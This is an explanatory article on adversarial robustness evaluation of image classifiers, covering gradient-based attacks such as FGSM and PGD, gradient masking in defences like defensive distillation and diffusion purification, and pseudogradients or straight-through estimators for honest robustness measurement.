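# Pseudogradients and gradient masking in adversarial robustness evaluation

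## How do attacks use gradients to measure robustness, and what is gradient masking?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace concern about it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by editing the e-mails. Research on it grew into a large field around 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes people can barely see cause neural networks to misclassify images.

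Researchers usually measure a network's robustness by attacking it. They run an algorithm that searches for damaging changes to a set of test images, then count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Nearly all the standard algorithms use the gradient of the network's loss to guide the search, so the measurement is only as reliable as the gradient. In some networks, damaging changes exist but the gradient is useless for finding them. This is called gradient masking. One remedy is a pseudogradient, which the attacker computes using false derivatives in a few chosen places.

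### Classifiers, losses and the gradient with respect to the input

A neural-network classifier takes in a list of numbers $x$, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image on a scale from 0 to 1, and puts out one score per class. The class with the highest score is the answer. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write the network as a chain of functions, one per layer:

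$$F(x) = f_n(\theta_n, f_{n-1}(\theta_{n-1}, \dots f_1(\theta_1, x)))$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weights of layer $i$, which training adjusts. MNIST is a widely used dataset of handwritten digits, with ten classes, one for each digit. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so $x$ has 784 components.

A loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures the network's error on an input $x$ with true class $y$ as a single number. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

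Training lowers the loss $J$ by changing the weights, which requires the derivative of $J$ with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives using the chain rule, which makes the derivative of a composed function the product of the derivatives of its parts. It starts at the loss and works back towards the input, multiplying in one layer at a time. Continuing to the input gives $\nabla_x J$, a list with one entry per pixel. An entry of 3 means that brightening that pixel by a tiny amount raises the loss by about three times that amount. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image while leaving the weights fixed. Because the gradient is a product, a single factor of zero makes all of it zero.

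An attacker needs the weights to compute $\nabla_x J$. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full access to the network's architecture and weights and to any defence around it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Papernot and colleagues showed that a black-box attack can succeed even in the most restrictive case, where the output is only a class label. They labelled synthetic images by querying a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a substitute network on those labels, and attacked the substitute. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. Robustness evaluations mostly assume the white-box case because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

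### The limit ε, and why small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network misclassifies it. The limit here is ε, the largest change that the attacker may make to any single component of the input:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Serban and colleagues point out that this maximum norm caps the change to each pixel without restricting how many pixels change. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, all 784 pixels may move by up to 0.3. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The usual limits are far smaller for colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Athalye and colleagues mostly use 0.031, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

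*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of why such changes work. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker who adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative raises the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, or $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ pixels with an average weight size of $m$. With 784 pixels, $m = 0.05$ and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 3.92. If the attacker instead chooses each direction at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change (for weights of equal size) is only 0.14. The difference comes from knowing the signs of the weights, which the attacker gets from the gradient.

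### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

Deep networks are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like weighted sums near any given input for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes one step:

$$\tilde{x} = \left[\, x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)) \,\right]_0^1$$

The sign function returns +1, −1 or 0 for each component. The brackets denote clamping, which sets components below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1 so that the result is still a valid image. Computing the step takes a single backpropagation. For logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, the step is exactly the worst possible change. On the task of telling threes from sevens, a step with ε = 0.25 raised such a classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%.

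In a deep network the gradient at $x$ may be out of date by the time the image has moved a distance ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small signed steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. This is the iterated method, I-FGSM. In the form that de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, uses, it starts from $\tilde{x}_0 = x$ and takes $M$ steps of size $\varepsilon/M$:

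$$\tilde{x}_{i+1} = \left[\, \tilde{x}_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{M}\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, \tilde{x}_i, y)) \,\right]_0^1, \qquad 0 \le i < M$$

The last image, $\tilde{x}_M$, is only a candidate because, as Kurakin and colleagues warn, these methods do not guarantee that the network will misclassify the image they produce. $M$ steps of that size cannot move a pixel more than ε from its starting value, so pixel values only need to be clamped to the range from 0 to 1. De Alfaro used $M = 10$.

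Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the matter as an optimisation problem: among all permitted changes, find the one with the highest loss. Their tool is projected gradient descent, PGD, which in this use climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)) \right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any component outside the permitted region to the nearest permitted value. This allows larger steps than in I-FGSM and lets the search move around the region and reverse direction. The search usually starts from a random permitted point, and the attacker often repeats it from several. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical recent setting of 20 steps, a step size of a quarter of ε and three restarts, and counted the worst outcome for each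 image.

To test how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points but reached very similar losses. The group conjectured that no attack relying on the loss gradient alone would find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist where such attacks can't find them.

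### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Robustness evaluations aim to measure true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. An attack cannot measure this exactly. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on that image, but if the attack finds none, either none exists or the search missed it. Accuracy under attack counts the image as robust in both cases, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

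The bound can be very loose, even for an undefended network. Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019), in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained standard networks of ReLU units (each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise) to 98.62% accuracy on MNIST, then attacked them with ε = 0.3. Their version of PGD, with 100 restarts of 100 steps for each image, left 81.20% accuracy, while ten steps of I-FGSM left 0.06%. Anyone who ran only PGD would have reported a fairly robust network. De Alfaro, who had seen the same pattern four months earlier, offers a plausible reason. This PGD follows the gradient itself, with step sizes set by an optimiser, so it mostly changes the pixels with large gradient entries, whereas the signed steps of I-FGSM push every pixel as far as ε allows.

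Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Failed attacks cannot show this, however many there are or however long they run, though a varied set makes it less likely that all of them missed a weakness.

Only a proof can limit true robust accuracy from below. A certified bound is the share of test inputs for which somebody has proved that the network's answer is right and that no change within ε can alter it. Writing $C$ for that share, $R$ for true robust accuracy and $A$ for accuracy under any attack,

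$$C \le R \le A$$

Unlike attacks, which can overestimate robust accuracy, proofs can underestimate it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the exact worst case takes too much computation for most networks, so a verifier usually computes a pessimistic estimate and certifies the input if even that estimate leaves the answer unchanged. Such a verifier never certifies a vulnerable input, but it may fail to certify a robust one. In the paper's small MNIST example, the upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%. A fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs, one that needed more computation certified 22%, and the two in sequence certified 36%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 36% and 48%. Comparing the two bounds can also reveal errors. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing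 Loss* (2025) reports that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, stayed above the certified figure at every perturbation limit tested. A lower accuracy would have meant that the certificate contained a mistake.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking", as an OpenAI post on adversarial examples also records. They applied it to defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is to replace the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored image. A tiny change to the input does not change the label, so there is no slope for an attack to follow. But they add that such models are often still vulnerable to adversarial examples that work on a smooth version of the same model.

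A classifier with one input is enough to show this. Let $x$ be the brightness of a spot, and let the classes be "dark" and "bright". The classifier first rounds $x$ down to a multiple of 0.1, which gives a staircase,

$$q(x) = \lfloor 10x \rfloor / 10$$

and then computes the probability of "bright" as $p = \sigma(z)$, with $z = 20\,(q(x) - 0.45)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take an input $x = 0.48$ whose true class is dark, and a limit of ε = 0.05. Rounding gives 0.4, so $p = \sigma(-1) = 0.27$. The answer is "dark", which is correct, and the loss is 0.31. At $x = 0.50$, rounding gives 0.5, $p$ jumps to 0.73, the answer flips to "bright" and the loss is 1.31. A change of 0.02 does it, well within the limit.

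Now for FGSM. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = \frac{dJ}{dz} \cdot \frac{dz}{dq} \cdot \frac{dq}{dx} = 0.27 \times 20 \times 0 = 0$$

The staircase is flat at 0.48, as it is everywhere except at the jumps, where it has no derivative. The gradient is therefore zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns 0.48 unchanged. I-FGSM also leaves it unchanged at each of its ten steps. PGD with a random start sometimes succeeds, but only by luck, because 30% of the permitted interval from 0.43 to 0.53 lies above the jump and a run that starts there has succeeded before it takes a step. Such luck is much less likely in high dimensions. If a misclassification required each of twenty particular pixels to land in the top 30% of its range, a random start would succeed about three times in a hundred billion.

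A second classifier, identical except for having 0.55 in place of 0.45, changes its answer only at $x = 0.6$. Every permitted input rounds to 0.4 or 0.5, and both give "dark", so the second classifier is robust at this input. Its gradient is also zero, so FGSM fails on it in the same way and cannot distinguish the robust classifier from the fragile one. Bounding $p$ does distinguish them, and requires no derivatives. Since $q$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, $p$ can reach 0.73 in the first classifier but never more than 0.27 in the second, which certifies that the second is robust at this input.

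The smooth version of the first classifier gives it away too. Replace the staircase with the straight line through the middle of its steps, $x - 0.05$. The derivative at 0.48 is now positive, FGSM moves the input to 0.53, and the original classifier, staircase and all, answers "bright". (To make the replacement in the derivative alone, with the staircase still in place on the forward pass, is to use a pseudogradient.)

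Masking can also occur without a staircase. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15, a common defence, and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 10.12% of the images when it used the network's own gradient, and on 38.54% when it used the gradient of a substitute network trained only on labels assigned by the first. The black-box attack did almost four times as well with less information, so the white-box attack had missed many adversarial examples. When the group trained with ε = 0.3 instead, the white-box and black-box attacks succeeded on 0.91% and 1.31% of the images, and they concluded that training against larger changes had blocked the black-box attack as well. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that an attacker can still get around a defence that hides the gradient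 without correcting the model's wrong predictions.

Cases like this call for a definition of gradient masking that covers more than zero gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a workable one, which says that a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Usefulness is a matter of degree, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring masking on a scale rather than as yes or no. That seems right, since a gradient that gets 60% of the signs correct is less useful than one that gets 95%, but much more useful than none.

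Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. The term excludes masking that a network acquires in training, where every layer is differentiable in the ordinary way but the learned weights make the gradient point in the wrong direction. The staircase has obfuscated gradients because no choice of weights after the rounding step could give it a slope. The network that Papernot and colleagues trained on FGSM examples has masked gradients but not obfuscated ones. The term covers accidental as well as deliberate obfuscation, so it applies even if a designer adds a rounding step to save memory. The cause can be an operation without a usable derivative, randomness when the network runs, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

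## What makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker?

Gradient masking can come from a network's design, as in the staircase, or from its training. A gradient can also be useless because the evaluator's code computes it incorrectly. An attacker can work around masking that was built into the design and can fix a bug, but may have to search much harder when the masking was learned in training.

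### Saturation and defensive distillation

The scores that a network assigns to the classes are called logits. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss follows from the probability of the true class $y$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad J = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the logarithm of the sum with respect to $z_i$ gives $p_i$, and differentiating $-z_y$ gives −1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The derivative is therefore the predicted probability minus the label,

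$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation starts from this error signal and multiplies everything else by it. With two classes and a correct answer whose logit leads by $g$, the signal has size $1/(1+e^g)$ for both classes, which is close to $e^{-g}$ when $g$ is large. Computers usually store such numbers in single precision (32 bits), with the following results:

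| Lead $g$ | Exact size of the signal | Stored, true class | Stored, other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

Single precision has no number between 1 and about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so once the lead passes about 17, the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1 and the true class's signal disappears. The other class's signal lasts until a lead of about 104, where it falls below the smallest positive number the format can hold.

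FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would still work if its direction were right. But when the logit gap is between 17 and 104, the direction is wrong too. The exact gradient is $p_j(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y)$, where $y$ is the true class and $j$ is the other class, but the computed gradient is only $p_j \nabla z_j$. The attack step is therefore chosen to raise the wrong class's score, but not to lower the true class's.

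The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature, and then runs the second network at $T = 1$. On one network, this reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰, which would happen if the largest logit's lead grew by 69. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

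Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the small gradients came from large logits. A network whose logits are divided by 100 in training learns to make them about 100 times larger. On MNIST, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. At $T = 1$ the logits are no longer scaled down, so they saturate the softmax.

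The main fix was to divide the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so any image that fools the softened copy also fools the real network. The attack switches pixels fully on or off until the network gives a chosen wrong answer, and it is limited to changing 112 pixels instead of by ε. At $T = 100$, the original attack succeeded on 0.45% of images, while the modified one succeeded on 96.4% and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an undefended network, the modified attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average, so distillation had added no security.

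In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner avoid the softmax. One of their losses for a target class $t$ is $\max(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\ 0)$, whose derivatives with respect to the largest non-target logit and the target logit are 1 and −1, however far apart the two logits are. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence. The change of temperature forces the masking, which in that sense was designed. The last stage of the masking, where a tiny number becomes zero, is a measurement error that a different loss removes.

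### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 and presented, without a proof, as having white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and defeated six of these completely and one partially. They sorted these cases of designed masking into three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because an operation has no usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. One defence transformed each photograph before classifying it, using methods that included JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. All three involve discrete choices, so the output changes in jumps. The strongest versions kept more than 60% accuracy under the designers' own attacks. Athalye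 and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation limit the designers had considered, using BPDA, which replaces the transformation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

Randomness causes a different problem. If a defence makes random choices each time it runs, one backpropagation gives the gradient for one set of choices, and the next run will use another. Suppose that a gradient component averages 1 over all the choices but varies around that average with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the correct sign 63% of the time, the average of 10 draws 85%, and the average of 100 draws more than 99.9%. This averaging is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It relies on the identity

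$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

in which $t$ is a random transformation and $f$ the classifier. The attacker estimates the right-hand side from a few samples at every step.

One random defence resized each image to between 299 and 330 pixels across and placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and considered an attack on many more computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of the combinations, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network erred ten times out of ten. Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off a random selection of units. Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a division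 by numbers close to zero reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

The third kind arises in long computations. Backpropagation through 100 repetitions of a step multiplies 100 factors. If each factor is 0.8, the product is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and if each is 1.2, it is about 80 million. PixelDefend, a defence that "purifies" an image by moving it towards images to which a generative model assigns high probability, involves such a computation. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ruled out an attack on the whole pipeline because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. An attack using BPDA, which skips the long computation on the backward pass, reduced accuracy to 9%.

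A change of variables can also help the attacker. If the purifier maps every image to one that a generator $h$ can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's input $z$ and attack $f(h(z))$, since a perfect purifier would leave $h(z)$ unchanged. Against Defense-GAN, a defence of this type for MNIST, this method found adversarial examples that would have defeated a perfect purifier. The actual purifier is imperfect and altered those examples, so Athalye and colleagues turned to BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images, their only partial success.

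### Masking that training produces

Learned masking can't be detected from an ordinary network's design. The simplest way to produce it is adversarial training with FGSM, in which the defender trains the network on images that FGSM has altered. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to each image, so the change carries information about the label. A network can learn to infer the label from the change and may then classify the altered images more accurately than the originals, an effect called label leaking.

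Training can also collapse. Accuracy under FGSM stays high while accuracy under attacks with several steps falls, sometimes to almost nothing. A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Let ε = 0.1, and let the true class's lead over the other class, after a change of δ to the input, be

$$m(\delta) = 1 - 5\delta - 50\delta^2 + 1500\delta^3$$

The network is right wherever the lead $m$ is positive. At δ = 0 the lead is 1 and slopes downwards, so FGSM moves to δ = +0.1, where the lead is 1.5 and the network is more confident than before. At δ = −0.1 the lead is −0.5, and the network is wrong. FGSM training uses only δ = 0 and δ = +0.1, where the loss is low, so it does not penalize such a curve. I-FGSM also fails, because it settles in a shallow dip near δ = 0.046, where the lead is still 0.81. PGD succeeds from the 38% of random starts that lie below −0.024. The masking in the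 FGSM-trained MNIST network described earlier was also learned.

Training against multi-step attacks is safer, but can still produce gradients that are useless to an attacker. TRADES, a widely used method, minimizes the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times the largest difference that an attack can find between the network's output probabilities on the clean and altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) with identical settings but different random seeds. Under ten steps of PGD, the second network looked more robust, keeping 28.7% accuracy to the first's 24.4%. Under AutoAttack, the first kept 20.3% and the second 10.4%. Most of the second network's drop in accuracy came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

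The training settings affect how often TRADES produces networks that mask their gradients. Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings and flagged those whose accuracy under PGD exceeded their accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. At a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 3, they flagged all ten networks trained on batches of 128 images, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 1 they flagged all ten at every batch size, and with β = 6 only one of the thirty. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated the problem for small batches at β = 3. In the run they followed closely, the network at times classified the altered training images better than the clean ones, which suggests that it had learned to defeat the particular attack used in training. Some networks recovered on their own later in training. Testing a single TRADES network only with PGD can therefore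 overestimate its robustness by chance.

Logit squeezing, which penalises large logits during training, also masks gradients, even though it does the opposite of distillation and small logits do not saturate. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* with two related methods. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of different clean images, and adversarial logit pairing pulls together those of an image and its adversarial version. Kannan et al. reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

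Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks on MNIST with logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, and attacked them with ε = 0.3. Standard PGD, with 40 small steps from one start, left the squeezed network with 70.6% accuracy. Taking 200 steps, each about twenty times larger, left 39.0%, and repeating that from 10,000 random starts left 5.0%. Going from the first attack to the last cut accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1% for clean logit pairing, but only from 95.2% to 88.0% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Plots of the loss around test images showed many separate peaks, and for some images very few starts led to a peak high enough to change the network's answer. Avoiding the exact gradient did not solve the problem, since SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs, left the squeezed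 network with 54.1% accuracy from a single start.

Adversarial logit pairing did better, keeping 88.9% on MNIST, but Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether its small advantage over ordinary adversarial training was real. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) is more favorable to squeezing, reporting results on CIFAR-10 that can beat adversarial training. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) finds that squeezing seems mostly to mask gradients but slightly improves robustness against gradient-free attacks. The networks differ, so the low figures do not directly refute the high ones, but they show that a high figure is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack used large steps and a great many restarts.

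### Terms that cancel, and training for privacy

Attackers often replace cross-entropy with the margin loss $z_{\max} - z_y$, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true class's logit. Its gradient is the sum of $\nabla z_{\max}$ and $-\nabla z_y$, and if these point in opposite directions, the sum follows the larger one. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input that starts at 0 and can be moved by up to 2 in either direction. If the two terms have slopes of −1 and +3, their sum is positive, so the attack moves the input right to +2, where the network is still correct. The network misclassifies the input at −2, which the attack would have reached by following the smaller term.

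Ma and colleagues measure the effect by taking the pixels where the two terms disagree, splitting them by which term is larger, summing the absolute gradient in each group, and dividing the larger total by the smaller. On several defences with high ratios, attacking with $z_{\max}$ alone fooled the network more often than attacking with the whole margin loss. Their attack therefore starts with one term, alternating between the two across restarts, and then switches to the full loss. It reduced the measured robustness of 6 of 17 adversarially trained models by more than two percentage points compared with the best earlier single attack. This is small compared with the drop for logit squeezing, but enough to change the ranking of defences with similar robustness. The network learns the imbalance during training, and Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains the network towards less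 than full confidence, as a major cause.

Masking also appears in networks that were not designed as defences. Differentially private training limits how much a network can reveal about any one training example by clipping each example's weight gradient to a maximum size $C$ and adding random noise proportional to both $C$ and a noise level σ. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, re-examined an earlier finding that some networks trained this way resist PGD. With σ = 2 and $C = 10$, PGD's success rate against their small MNIST network stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%.

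Boenisch and colleagues then used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Within a Euclidean distance of 1, it succeeded on 98.3% of images against the private network and on 19.1% against the same architecture without privacy. The network that had appeared robust was therefore much more fragile than the other. The private networks had more zero gradients, and their other gradients ranged far more widely, from about −200 to 200 in one layer instead of −10 to 10. Architecture also mattered, since PGD reached a 100% success rate against a different private network with the same σ and $C$. This masking is also learned, as a side effect of training for privacy.

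### Gradients that the evaluator computes wrongly

Diffusion-based purification is a more recent defence similar to PixelDefend. It uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. The defence adds random noise to the input to drown out small adversarial changes, uses the model to remove the noise step by step, and classifies the result. DiffPure, the best-known version, takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10. GDMP takes four rounds of 36 steps and steers each step towards the original input, a technique called guidance.

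Backpropagation through all these steps normally requires more memory than evaluators have. DiffPure's designers approximated the gradient with the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) instead differentiated a shorter surrogate process with steps five times as long. Others used checkpointing, which saves the image after each step and recomputes everything else during backpropagation. Checkpointing gives the exact gradient if the code is right.

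Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that the existing code was not right, and measured the errors one at a time:

- **Rounding of time.** A common software library stored the time of each denoising step in one number format, and the checkpointing code recomputed it in another. The tiny discrepancies accumulated, and at DiffPure's usual setting the error was as large as the gradient itself.
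- **Missing guidance.** The input influences GDMP's result through the guidance as well as directly. The guidance is itself a gradient, so following this path takes second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. At GDMP's full length the error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.
- **Mismatched steps.** The code for *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) ran the purifier with short steps and then applied gradients meant for long steps to the saved images.
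- **Too few samples.** Evaluators typically averaged 10 to 20 random runs, while the average kept getting steadier up to about 64.

Kassis and colleagues wrote corrected code and repeated earlier evaluations on 256 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255:

| Defence | An attack succeeds if | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy with corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | one run on the final image errs | 62.11% | 48.05% |
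| GDMP | one run on the final image errs | 24.53% | 19.53% |
| DiffPure, attacked with DiffHammer | any of ten runs errs | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| GDMP, attacked with DiffHammer | any of ten runs errs | 27.54% | 7.81% |

The earlier figure in the first row comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which tried to compute exact gradients but had a bug that made them less effective than an approximation. The table does not show that exact gradients always beat approximations. The surrogate process had already brought DiffPure to 48.28%, and *DiffAttack* (2023) had reached 46.88%, although the corrected attack used only ten steps and earlier ones used up to 100.

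The largest drop was for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so attack code that omits the guidance gradients has no usable gradient. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 2.73%. However, the scoring rule changed along with the gradients, and the new figure counts an image as lost if the defence misclassifies it in any of 128 runs. Under that rule, a defence that erred on 3% of its runs would lose 98% of images. Kassis and colleagues also took a majority vote over the runs, which is a fairer measure of the damage, and found an accuracy of 25.78%, still a drop of 67 points.

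Kassis and colleagues also dispute the reasoning behind DiffHammer. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all the random runs, as EOT does, can mislead an attack, and that the attack should concentrate on the vulnerable runs. With corrected gradients and majority voting, DiffHammer beat the standard attack on DiffPure by only three images and did clearly worse on GDMP. When one misclassification in ten runs was enough to count as a failure, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but this gap is 18 images out of 256, which seems rather many for that.

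DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under majority voting even with correct gradients, so not all of its measured robustness came from bugs. The group later defeated it with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. *TARO* (2026) confirms that this attack reduces a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, and proposes a more robust purifier. These later results concern a different kind of change and do not measure accuracy within ε. The faulty gradients, however, were purely a measurement error, because the defences had usable gradients all along.

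## What is a pseudogradient, and why can a false derivative point the right way?

When a layer is flat or its derivatives are misleading, an attacker can change how backpropagation treats that layer without changing the network itself. The forward pass still runs the real network, so every score and loss is correct. The backward pass multiplies an invented derivative for that layer by the true derivatives of all the others. De Alfaro calls the invented derivative a pseudoderivative and the product a pseudogradient.

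### One changed factor in the chain rule

Let the network be a chain of layers, with $h_0 = x$, $h_i = f_i(h_{i-1})$ and a loss $J$ that depends on the last output $h_n$. Let $D_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of layer $i$ at $h_{i-1}$. If layer $k$ has no usable derivative, the attacker chooses some matrix $P_k$ to stand in for $D_k$:

$$\nabla_x J = D_1^\top \cdots D_k^\top \cdots D_n^\top\, \nabla_{h_n} J, \qquad \tilde\nabla_x J = D_1^\top \cdots P_k^\top \cdots D_n^\top\, \nabla_{h_n} J$$

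The tilde marks the pseudogradient. All the values $h_i$ come from the real forward pass, and several layers can have pseudoderivatives at once. Pseudoderivatives take little code to implement in PyTorch, which de Alfaro used, because it lets a programmer specify a function's output and its derivative separately.

In the staircase classifier, the chain rule gave 0.27 × 20 × 0 = 0. Replacing the staircase's derivative with 1 gives a pseudogradient of 0.27 × 20 × 1 = 5.4. FGSM then moves the input from 0.48 to 0.53, which the classifier rounds to 0.5, and the answer flips to "bright". For the robust classifier, which has a threshold of 0.55 instead of 0.45, the pseudogradient is 0.95. FGSM again moves the input to 0.53, but the answer stays "dark" because 0.5 is below the threshold. An attack succeeds only if the real network misclassifies the image, so a false derivative can make an attack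 miss an adversarial example but can't produce a false success.

This construction has several names, including "straight-through estimator", which Bengio, Léonard and Courville introduced in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) for backpropagating through a hard threshold as if it were the identity function, whose derivative is 1. They credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Yin, Lyu and colleagues, in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019), trace it to the perceptron of the 1950s, a single unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. The perceptron's training rule adds $(y - \hat y)\,x$ to the weights, where $y$ is the correct output and $\hat y$ the actual one. This is a gradient step on half the squared error, with the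 threshold's derivative set to 1.

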